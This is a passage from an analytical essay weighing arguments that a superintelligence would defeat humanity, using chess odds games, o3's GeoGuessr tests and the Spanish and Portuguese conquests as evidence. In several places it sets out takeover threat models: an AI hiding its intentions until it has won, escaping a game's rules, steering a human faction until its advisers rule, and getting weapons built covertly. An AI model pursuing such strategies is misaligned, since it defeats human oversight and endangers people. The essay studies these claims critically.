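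The joke mocks the sceptics, but Tessa's explanation also shows what forecasters of takeover lack. Chess ratings are based on many past games, and humanity has never played a superintelligence, so nobody can look up d for that contest. Nor does anybody know whether a single scale works as well for conflicts outside chess. The formula's prediction is only as certain as the estimate of the gap. A person who thinks a gap of 800 points and no gap at all are equally likely should expect a score of about 0.75. To expect 0.90, they would have to be about 82 per cent sure of the 800-point gap.

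### When the inference fails

The forecast that a grandmaster will win depends on four conditions: the grandmaster has a known goal, the grandmaster is much better than the opponent at the relevant skill, skill can affect the result of the game, and the starting position isn't too lopsided.

People rarely think about a chess player's goal because they assume it is to win. A grandmaster bribed to lose will lose just as reliably. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, the visiting master drags out his game with Humman so that Humman can learn something, and lets some of the youngest children capture a piece or two.

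Nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so the forecaster has to rely on the argument that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. A thought experiment on Arbital offers some support. People who found a giant alien machine might work out from its pipes and superconducting cables that it moves energy around efficiently, without knowing what the energy is for. Similarly, someone might be surer of the strategies an AI would use than of its final aims. But skill only makes it likely that the AI gets what it wants. The forecaster has to argue separately that the AI's win would be humanity's loss, whereas the rules of chess guarantee that one player's win is the other's loss.

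Noughts and crosses leaves almost no room for skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, so a superintelligence that had to play by the rules would do no better. Arbital adds that the machine might not stay within the rules. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. People could therefore rely on this limit only if they were confident that they could confine the AI to the game.

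Skill doesn't help anyone call coin tosses. A chess grandmaster and a novice will both be right about half the time. If a conflict between humanity and an AI depended mostly on luck, the AI's intelligence would help it little.

Skill helps in forecasting the weather, but only up to a point. A good forecaster does better than a bad one for the next few days, but neither can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this limit with a pinball bouncing between round disks. Even if someone measures the ball's position to within the width of an atom, the error grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces.

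Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that companies and countries are similarly chaotic because they involve many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another. Past a certain horizon, they say, the cleverest planner can't beat a simple rule of thumb. They therefore expect an AI to have a much bigger advantage as an engineer than as a chief executive. They cite data from Swedish army entrance tests, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, against 1.2 for doctors. The company heads nevertheless earned about three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the differences in scores are small and an AI far outside the human range might perform differently.

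The fusion-reactor example suggests a better reply, which is that an agent can correct errors quickly instead of forecasting far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play for far more than 12 bounces this way. Chaos is therefore a serious problem for an AI that depends on an elaborate ten-year plan, but less of one for an AI that can react faster than its opponents, provided it already controls something to react with.

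### Giving up a queen

The starting position is the condition that chess players can test directly, because they have long played games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this tradition to challenge the AI safety communicator Robert Miles. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details of how the amateur would lose. titotal, who writes under a pseudonym, has an Elo rating of roughly 1100. The chess engine Stockfish 14 has a rating of about 3549, and the formula gives titotal a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating it from a normal start. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. titotal's strategy was to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, which made the extra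 queen count for more and left the engine less to work with.

titotal won far less often when Stockfish's handicap was smaller. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish began without its two bishops. When it began without a rook, titotal lost around 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. This is surely right, since even a perfect player would lose with only a king.

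But the experiment was a poor guide to where that point lies, because Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps that people are likely to fall into. In the 2023 discussion of titotal's post, a reader wondered whether someone could use the huge records of online chess to build an engine with a superhuman ability to trick people in handicap games, though the reader had no way of knowing which tricks it would use.

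Programmers soon adapted Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, into bots built to play at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) invited people to work through a series of handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks. According to a post in the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds*, players rated below 1500 might need that much help to win, depending on the time limit. The post also reported that a grandmaster had lost to Leela despite starting two knights ahead, a result that had seemed unimaginable a year earlier.

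Stronger players have since taken on the bots. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event with slower games, prize money and precautions against cheating. Kaufman offered $300 in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight.

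| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
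| Queen for a knight | Mostly international masters | About 3 minutes | Over 86 per cent after 300 games |
| Queen for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drawn match |

The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, which implies a gap of about 155 points. Adding that to the opponents' average gives Leela a rating of 2321 without a rook. Against the top grandmasters at blitz, the same calculation gives 2909. Leela's rating was therefore almost 600 points lower in the longer games, even though the opponents in Jerusalem were much weaker. Leela itself played at blitz speed in both cases, so the difference comes from people having more time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in a slow game, a player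 rated about 2400 should break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

Some of the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that once people start winning consistently, they stop playing or choose a harder handicap, whereas those who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and play worse as a result. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because they were part of an organised event, and prize money gave the players a reason to take them seriously.

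Those games also show how someone can lose from a winning position. Leela kept the board complicated until its opponent overlooked something, then slowly built on the mistake. Nobody in Jerusalem who started a rook up beat Leela with an accuracy below 97 per cent, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Some players lost with an accuracy of 90 to 92 per cent.

This doesn't undermine titotal's principle, but it should make people less confident about how big an advantage is enough to win. An extra queen was plenty for an amateur against Stockfish. Against an engine built to play at a material disadvantage, most masters couldn't win at blitz with an extra queen and one knight fewer, although Xiong did. As titotal acknowledges, the games can't show how many missiles or data centres are equivalent to a queen.

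titotal thinks the imbalance could be enormous if people caught a rogue AI early. It would face all the world's militaries while still depending on humans for its electricity and its servers, and it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile" on its way to a server farm. One reader answered that a superintelligence wouldn't let people know there was a fight until it had already secured its victory. In chess, both players know when the game has begun. An AI that could hide its intentions would have some choice over the starting position, and could wait for a better one.

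The same writer has replied elsewhere that waiting is risky when other AIs are on the way. An AI that expects a more powerful rival with different goals might have to act before it is ready, and its failure would warn people about the others. This seems plausible for AIs that are somewhat better than people at planning, but it is less reassuring if the first AI to try is strong enough to succeed.

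### Whether skill carries over

titotal has also questioned whether skill in one domain carries over to another. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed in wild conspiracy theories, and this did nothing to harm his chess. Training removes the flaws that get in the way of whatever developers train an AI to do, but it can leave other flaws untouched, and nobody sets out to train an AI to conquer the planet. An AI might then be brilliant at its job and inept at taking over.

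A commenter replied that developers do train AIs in many of the skills a takeover would need, such as strategic planning, persuasion, cybersecurity and running large organisations. These skills are much closer to taking control than chess is to judging conspiracy theories. The commenter added that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, while people don't usually improve at so many things at once.

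titotal's other argument is about specialists. The winner of a triathlon would lose to a relay team made up of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Likewise, a general AI might lose to a collection of specialised AIs under human control. The definition of superintelligence settles part of this, because an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every task doesn't have Fischer's problem. It doesn't settle whether such an AI would also beat the best specialised machines, or whether the first AI to attempt a takeover would be a superintelligence at all. Someone who accepts the chess argument can still doubt that it applies to the systems that developers will build first.

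### When people have AI tools too

Barak and Edelman expand on the Understanding AI reviewer's point that people could have their own AI advisers. They distinguish AIs that do short-term work, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, from AIs that pursue strategies over years. People can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits without trusting the AI's wider plans. They think the relevant contest is between people with short-term AIs and an AI with its own long-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt the second would have much of an advantage. People might also use AI to write software that they could formally prove secure, which would make hacking much harder.

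Chess provides some evidence that tools can close a gap in skill. Kasparov beat the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match. A month later they played again with computers to help them and drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* contains a good reply. After losing, Humman offers to team up with the master because they must have different strengths and could cover each other's weaknesses. The master declines because Humman can't tell him anything useful about chess. Kasparov and Topalov still understood things about chess that their computers didn't, but engines have since improved so much that, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge, nobody needs a human in the loop. A person who overruled a modern engine would mostly make its play worse.

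But Barak and Edelman's argument only requires people to decide what the AI's work is for and check the results, not to improve on it. If people can do that, their own skill matters much less, and the Elo formula should use the gap between the rogue AI and the best AI that people still control, which could be quite small. This is a strong objection to the simple version of the chess argument, in which a lone amateur faces the machine.

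It depends on people having tools they can trust that are nearly as good as the opponent. If people must understand each piece of work before using it, they will be slow, and they may have to reject the best ideas because they can't tell why those ideas would work. If they don't check, they are relying on the AI's loyalty. Short-term and long-term AI have also become harder to distinguish now that models work as agents, though these models are still a long way from carrying out a strategy that lasts for years.

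### Judging from below what is possible

Even someone who accepts that a superintelligence would beat us at any contest of skill might say that some feats are impossible for anyone. Scott Alexander's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) sets out this disagreement. A chimpanzee might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it can't imagine ladders, arrows or helicopters. Perhaps people are just as bad at judging what a superintelligence couldn't do. The sceptic answers that humans have much better imaginations than chimpanzees. We can't build starships, but we can tell stories about them, so a starship wouldn't come as a complete surprise. Arbital offers a case in between. Someone in the eleventh century would have understood the idea of cooling a house with river water, but couldn't have told from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work.

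Alexander thought he had found some real evidence in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. The journalist Kelsey Piper had shown OpenAI's o3 model a picture of a beach, and it had correctly named the beach. Alexander tried o3 on five harder pictures. One was a featureless plain from Google Street View, and the others were his own old photographs, which weren't online. He removed the hidden data from the files and flipped the images.

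o3 named the right region for the plain, which was near the border between Texas and New Mexico, and when pressed for a more precise answer it was about 110 miles off. It correctly placed a picture of some rocks and an invented flag just north-east of Gorak Shep in Nepal. It named the wrong university for a dormitory room but dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007, and Alexander had taken it in about 2005. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest and, when given a picture of the whole house, guessed Minnesota. The last picture, a zoomed-in piece of the Mekong River in Thailand, was close to a plain brown rectangle. The Mekong was o3's fourth guess and became its first after Alexander said the picture dated from 2008, although o3 chose a stretch over a thousand miles away.

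Later tests make some of the successes look less like magic. Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player, lost to o3 only narrowly. Willison (2025) reports that o3 guessed better in just two of five rounds, but was close enough in those two to win on points. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander concluded from readers' tests that o3 was good at places where tourists take a lot of pictures and much worse elsewhere. The beach and the Nepalese trail were popular spots, but the house in Michigan wasn't.

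The test is still a useful warning about judging abilities greater than one's own. Most people who looked at the rocks would have said that nobody could place them, and they would have been wrong because they didn't know how much information the picture contained. If they had said the same of the lawn, they would have been right, at least about o3. An ordinary viewer has little basis for telling these two cases apart beforehand. Similarly, a forecaster who says that a superintelligence could do some apparently impossible thing and a sceptic who says that it couldn't both have little basis for their claims without an argument from physics or from how much information is available.

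Alexander found the results slightly reassuring, because o3 seemed to be using clues people could understand, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky. But he wasn't sure whether his reaction was a saner view of AI or just the way astonishing things always look once they have happened.

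## Guns arriving by sea and other unforeseen advantages

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to beat humanity with something people didn't know was possible. They illustrate this with the Spanish conquest of Mexico rather than chess, where both players know all the legal moves before they start. The Aztecs had never seen a gun when Cortés's ships reached their coast in 1519, so none of them could have named it as a weapon they might face. Anyone who warned that they might lose to the people on the ships would still have been right.

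Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in a few sentences of the book's chapter 6, which Transformer's *Book Review* quotes. They guess that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They write that this "has usually happened" when groups with different levels of technology meet, and compare it to the Aztecs facing guns. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a "very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call how it would do so.

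*foyle's shortform*, a forum thread, quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky tells the story at more length. An Aztec on the coast sees a ship bigger than his people could build. Someone works out how many men could fit on it and concludes that the Aztec warriors could defeat them. Someone else says that people with better ships may also have better weapons, perhaps magic sticks that make a noise and cause whoever they point at to fall over. The first speaker asks where that idea came from, since nobody knows how to make such a stick. In another version, people in 1825 are waiting for a portal to open from 2025. They reason that only a few soldiers could get through, but a tank comes out.

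Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, gives a similar account in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), and adds that the number of spears the defenders have hardly matters if the newcomers can shoot them from a distance. In *The end is nigh* (2025), a review for The Spectator, Ball complains that the sceptics in the book's parables scoff at a wiser alarmist shortly before they die horribly. This is a fair complaint about parables, because the writer decides who turns out to be right. The real conquests are better evidence because nobody invented them to make a point about AI.

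### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. When groups with very different levels of technology fight, the more advanced group usually wins by means the other group didn't know were possible.
2. A superintelligence's technology would be far ahead of humanity's.
3. So if the two fought, humanity would probably lose to something it could not have named in advance.

History is supposed to support the first premise. It has no bearing on the second, which is a claim about AI.

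The same story supports a more modest argument against sceptics who reason that if nobody can name the weapon, there probably isn't one. An Aztec who reasoned that way in 1518 would have been wrong, and a single case is enough to show that the inference is unsafe. According to *We'd Lose*, the page of online resources for chapter 6, the book itself takes up the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. The story helps with that objection too, because guns don't break those laws either, and the Aztecs just hadn't discovered everything the laws allow.

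The first premise needs more than a single case because it contains the word "usually". To support it, someone has to count the times the advanced group lost and check that the winners won by means the losers hadn't known about.

### What defeated the Aztecs

The fullest attempt to apply the conquests to AI is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the forecast scenario "AI 2027". Kokotajlo acknowledges taking his facts from Wikipedia. By his account, Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants.

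The Aztecs learned about guns within days of Cortés's landing, when he fired his cannon and galloped his horses in front of envoys from the emperor, Moctezuma. The envoys' painters took pictures of both back to the capital. The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan more than six months later, and the city fell in August 1521, over two years after the Aztecs had learned about the weapon they could not have predicted. The shock of guns may have won the Spaniards some early battles and allies, but it had worn off by the siege.

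Guns were also a fairly small part of the Spanish advantage. Handguns of the period were slow to load and hard to aim, and Cortés had few of them. Cannon were more useful, mostly for knocking down walls. Steel mattered in every fight, because Aztec swords had obsidian edges, which cut flesh very well but shatter against armour. Horses probably mattered more than guns or steel. A few riders could break up a much larger body of men who hadn't learned to hold long pikes against a charge, a skill the Aztecs never quite mastered.

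A shipwright in Cortés's force supervised the building of 13 brigantines, small sailing ships with cannon, and Tlaxcalan porters carried the parts over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs had about 400 canoes, but the brigantines could smash through them, cut off the island city's food and protect the troops advancing along the causeways. Cortés probably could not have taken the city without them.

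He also needed an army, and nearly all of it was Indigenous. Kokotajlo puts the final assault at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The most important ally was the city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* mentions that Tlaxcala received exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and somewhat better jobs under Spanish rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies too.

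Before any of that, Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and governed through him for months. The arrangement collapsed in 1520. Cortés left for the coast to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and while he was away his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose against them. Despite their guns, steel and horses, the Spaniards lost hundreds of men as they fought their way out at night.

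Smallpox reached the Aztecs the same year. It killed a large part of the population and Moctezuma's successor, who had ruled for less than three months. It also killed Tlaxcalans, including some of their leaders, but most of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children.

The Spaniards' weapons surprised the Aztecs at first, but the Aztecs learned. The Spaniards' strategy surprised them when Cortés seized an emperor who had received him as a guest. Disease surprised them most, and they couldn't have foreseen it in 1519 however hard they thought. But the Spaniards hadn't planned it and didn't understand it either. If smallpox decided the war, then the invaders won in Mexico through enormous luck, and their victory doesn't support the first premise.

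### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa comes closest to the story about magic sticks. On 16 November 1532, Atahualpa entered the square at Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, to meet Pizarro, who had promised to come in peace but had hidden 168 soldiers in the surrounding buildings. The soldiers fired cannon and a few handguns, and then the horsemen charged. The noise and the horses caused a panic, and the Spaniards killed thousands of people in a couple of hours without losing a man.

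Guns started the panic, but horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing, and Pizarro got his chance only because Atahualpa entered the square. A large Inca army camped nearby didn't attack, probably in part because its commanders feared for the emperor's life, and for months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner. An epidemic, possibly smallpox spreading ahead of the Spaniards, had already helped cause a civil war, in which Atahualpa had only just beaten his brother.

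When Pizarro captured Atahualpa at Cajamarca, he was copying what Cortés had done to Moctezuma thirteen years earlier. The Incas appear to have known nothing about it. This makes Cajamarca an awkward example for people who think a warning needn't describe a path. A vague warning that the strangers might win would have done Atahualpa little good, since he could already see that they were armed and unfamiliar. A short account of Moctezuma's last months would have given him reason to keep his distance. Nobody can give a similar account of a superintelligence, because none has conquered anyone.

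The Inca rebellion that followed also counts against Bourgon's remark about spears. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards did not conquer the last independent Inca state until 1572.

Neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso de Albuquerque's success in the Indian Ocean, so his campaigns are useful evidence for anyone who thinks a small force can win without them. The first Portuguese ships had arrived there in 1498. Usually with about a thousand European soldiers, Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, and gained lasting control of Hormuz in 1515. Kokotajlo says he had completed his plan by 1513, but that year the defenders of Aden, the port guarding the entrance to the Red Sea, drove him off.

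Albuquerque's conquests don't support the idea of an unimaginable weapon. The peoples around the Indian Ocean had guns, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon and powder than he did. Portuguese ships were sturdier and carried heavy guns better. More surprisingly, the Portuguese used them to seize the ports that controlled the trade routes and make other people's merchants pay for safe passage. Albuquerque also wanted much less than Cortés or Pizarro. He took harbours and left the great land empires of Asia alone.

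### Kokotajlo's precedents

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows little about the place it is invading and is divided by quarrels. He thought the conquistadors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly so. He guessed that experience had also given them more strategic and diplomatic cunning. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

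He didn't think an AI would need swarms of nanobots. It might need only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda, and it might start by advising one human faction in a war with another. By the end of the war, the AI advisers would be in charge, and the humans who obeyed them would be putting down the rest.

Kokotajlo's lesson from the conquistadors differs from the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others who fear AI takeover agree with him that the conquistadors won by ordinary means. They fought battles and sieges, and a few sizeable advantages were enough to bring down an empire that depended on a fragile balance among its neighbours. People have likewise killed off most of the world's chimpanzees in about a century, largely by cutting down forests, poaching and spreading disease. If an AI would win in such ordinary ways, forecasters can describe at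 least roughly how, and they have less excuse for leaving it out.

#### The predictions

After the essay appeared, Kokotajlo decided to read about the conquests more thoroughly, beginning with William H. Prescott's 1840s histories of Mexico and Peru. Before getting far into them, he wrote down what he expected to find and how confident he was, and he later posted the results.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
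|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though Prescott gives no figures |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The book shows disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Ambiguous or no |
| Cortés knew more about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans than Aztec leaders did | 90% | Probably, but by less than expected |
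| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| In order of importance: steel armour, horses, steel weapons, guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| In Peru, disease mattered mainly by reducing troop numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes, he even questioned Cortés beforehand |
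| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |

Excluding the ranking of weapons, which he expected to get wrong, he had an average confidence of 78 per cent in his nine predictions and counted seven of them (also 78 per cent) as right or probably right. Few people who argue from history test themselves this way, and it makes his conclusions more believable. But he graded the predictions himself, several were vague, as a reader pointed out, and most of the answers came from one nineteenth-century author.

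The verdicts are more informative than the score. Kokotajlo had explained the conquests largely by cunning, but he judged that prediction unclear for the Aztecs. He thought the Aztecs had made mistakes but couldn't tell how unreasonable those mistakes were at the time. They also had excellent intelligence about Cortés almost from the day he landed. The clearest support was for a gap in experience, since the Aztecs learned about cannon, cavalry and night attacks by losing battles to them.

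He put Cortés's chances without smallpox somewhere above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. An Aztec in 1519 who knew all about guns, horses and steel, but could not have known about smallpox, might then reasonably have bet on his own side.

#### The argument about disease

The most serious objection to the essay was that disease was the main cause of the European conquests. A reader, Matthew Barnett, cited Jared Diamond and other writers who hold that Old World epidemics destroyed American societies before the Europeans could conquer them. At first Kokotajlo partly conceded the point and limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the limit.

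Part of the disagreement is about how much disease weakened the defenders. Suppose a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size. If disease kills 90 per cent of the people there and their strength falls in proportion, the invaders are still beating an opponent 1,000 times their size, which is almost as remarkable. But a society that loses nine people in ten may also lose its commanders, its tax collectors and its ability to feed an army, so its strength could fall by 99.9 per cent. The ratio would then be only ten to one, which leaves much less to explain. Another reader noted that armies tend to collapse after losing about a quarter of their men. Kokotajlo thought the first epidemics killed closer to half the population than to 90 per cent.

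In Mexico, the order of events weakens the case that disease explains the Spanish conquest. Cortés had captured the emperor and was ruling from the capital before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic hit his allies as well as his enemies. The case is stronger in Peru, where disease arrived before Pizarro and helped cause the civil war that he exploited.

Disease may have mattered more after the fighting than during it. Over the next century the Indigenous population of central Mexico fell by roughly 80 or 90 per cent, which left the Spaniards' former allies unable to enforce the treaties that the Spaniards had broken. A force could therefore win a war through skill and alliances but keep permanent control because of an epidemic.

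Another reader doubted that "conquest" was the right word and recommended revisionist historians such as Matthew Restall and J. C. Sharman. On this view, Cortés and Pizarro helped local rebels destroy two young and unpopular empires and for a long time controlled little outside the main cities, while the Portuguese became one minor power among many in Asia. Kokotajlo replied that people are conquered once they lose any realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. That seems the right test, and it is close to the one forecasters use for AI. It also makes the Indian Ocean a much weaker precedent, because for a long time the states there could still push the Portuguese out of one port or another.

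### Encounters that went the other way

In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese out of Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong, and fighters in Florida fatally wounded the Spanish conquistador Juan Ponce de León.

The Portuguese at Tunmen belonged to the same enterprise that had captured Malacca ten years earlier, and they had the same kind of ships and guns. The Ming commander, Wang Hong, blockaded them with a much larger fleet until the survivors slipped away. The Chinese also beat another Portuguese squadron that arrived the next year. By then they had begun to copy Portuguese cannon, with help from Chinese men who had worked for the Portuguese. Portugal got a settlement at Macau in the 1550s because Chinese officials allowed it.

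The Norse reached North America five centuries before Cortés. Wood from their camp at L'Anse aux Meadows in Newfoundland was cut with metal tools in 1021. They had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, and the people they met had neither. According to the Icelandic sagas, the Norse liked the land but left because they expected to live there in constant fear of attack. In one saga, the defenders have a surprise weapon, a large dark ball that they hurl from a pole, and it makes such a horrible noise when it lands that the Norse run away. The sagas date from some two centuries later, so this detail may be unreliable. The Norse were also very few and far from their small, poor colony in Greenland, and they brought no known epidemic.

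The Mapuche of southern Chile had the hardest test, because they faced the same Spaniards who had beaten the Incas. Their leader Lautaro had been a groom for Pedro de Valdivia, the Spanish governor, and had learned how horses and cavalry worked. In 1553 his forces killed Valdivia and destroyed his column. The Mapuche soon had their own cavalry. After a rising that began in 1598, they forced the Spaniards to abandon their towns south of the Biobío river, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier. The Mapuche held most of that land until the Chilean army occupied it in the second half of the nineteenth century.

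The Mapuche also suffered epidemics, and they started without steel or horses. But they had no emperor to kidnap or capital to besiege, and they had time to learn. The same was true of the Maya, who lived in many small states and held out in places until 1697. Centralised empires fell faster because whoever held the centre could give orders to everyone else. Modern societies resemble the Mapuche and Maya in having many governments, but they resemble the centralised empires in depending on a few networks, companies and suppliers for much of what they do.

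### What a fair sample would contain

People remember the conquests of Mexico and Peru because they were spectacular, but historians rarely write much about expeditions that failed. Because of this selection bias, someone who collects famous examples will find that small, advanced forces nearly always won, regardless of how often they really did.

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking and replied that three astonishing conquests by people from the same small part of Europe, within a few decades, could hardly be a coincidence. He also hadn't heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing, but he needed a third example, predicted that one would exist and went looking. This is better than choosing three stories he already knew, but he was looking for a success, and someone looking for a failure could have found Tunmen. The three cases also aren't fully independent, because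 Pizarro copied Cortés.

A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate how likely a new one is. A fair one must be defined without looking at who won. For the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would include every first serious contact between peoples with very different technology, so expeditions that starved, turned back or lost would count as much as those that succeeded.

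A full list of historical comparisons would also include powerful visitors who didn't try to conquer anyone. Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led fleets with tens of thousands of men as far as East Africa. His ships were bigger than any that most people on those coasts could have built. He used force in Sumatra and Ceylon, but mostly he traded, exchanged gifts and went home, and then the Chinese government stopped the voyages. An African version of Yudkowsky's man on the coast would have been right that the visitors could defeat his people, but wrong to expect that they would. A forecast that a superintelligence would defeat us therefore also needs an argument that it would have a motive to try.

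Nobody seems to have made a full count. Asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo roughly guessed that there were one to two failures of similar size for every Spanish success in the Americas, which would mean a success rate between a third and a half. That is impressive for forces so badly outnumbered, and it should worry anyone who thinks outnumbering an opponent guarantees safety. But it doesn't fit easily with "usually", and it is well below what an easy call would require.

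Who won also depends on when one judges the outcome. The Mapuche had won after ten years but lost by 1900, as had nearly every other Indigenous nation in the Americas. The later date favors the forecasters, but the gap in technology had grown enormously by then, so the later defeats are evidence about a much bigger gap than the one in 1553. Some countries used the extra time to catch up. Japan, for example, could not match the American warships that arrived in 1853, but within a few decades it had built a modern army and navy without being conquered.

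The gap is also hard to measure. A critic of the essay said that Spain's technological advantage was vastly greater than Kokotajlo had claimed. Kokotajlo answered that it looked modest on paper, and that people underestimate how much such advantages are worth in battle. He may be right about that, but if people judge the gap by the result, the first premise can't fail, because whichever side won will count as the more capable one. A useful estimate has to be based on what observers could have compared before the fighting.

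### From conquistadors to machines

Some advantages are certainly impossible for the losers to foresee. No Aztec in 1518 could have predicted cavalry or smallpox, so Mexico is an example even though guns did less there than the story suggests. Yudkowsky's version with the portal is a clearer example, because no epidemic or local ally complicates it. Nobody in 1825 could have described a nuclear weapon, and most people still couldn't in 1944. This is enough to answer a sceptic who treats our failure to name a weapon as proof that none exists.

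The evidence only partly supports the claim that unforeseen advantages are common whenever the gap in capability is large. Large gaps do seem to make victory more likely, and the wars of the nineteenth century are better evidence of this than those of the sixteenth. But the losers in those nineteenth-century wars mostly knew about the weapons they faced. At Omdurman in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and artillery killed about 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost fewer than 50 men, though the Sudanese army had some modern guns of its own. A forecaster can therefore make a stronger argument by predicting that the weaker side would lose, without also claiming that unknown technology would be the cause. That argument makes it more reasonable to ask which known weapons the AI would use and how it would get enough of them.

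History can't show that an AI would have an advantage of this kind. That depends on what undiscovered technologies physics allows, how quickly an AI could find them, and whether it could build them. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, which takes the comparison seriously, acknowledges that it relies on assumptions that might not hold, including that attempts to align AI fail and that several AIs compete with each other. Kraus also considers it an open question whether an AI with hostile aims would succeed.

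The comparison with Cortés also leaves out where an AI would start. Cortés arrived with weapons already made in Europe, and the tank in Yudkowsky's story comes through the portal ready to fire. An AI would start on computers its opponents own, with no factories elsewhere. It would have to get its weapons made in the defenders' country without the defenders realising what the parts were for. But it would know their languages, laws and machines far better than Cortés knew Mexico, where he negotiated through interpreters.

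The brigantines are the best precedent for that situation. Cortés had scuttled the ships he came in, and his men salvaged the ironwork and rigging. The timber was Mexican, and so were most of the people who cut and carried it. He supplied a design that nobody else in the country knew, and found allies who were willing to build the ships because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. An AI in a similar position would need people to build what it designed, or robots that people had already built. How likely it is to get either depends much more on companies and governments today than on what happened in 1521.

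## How added detail changes a scenario's probability

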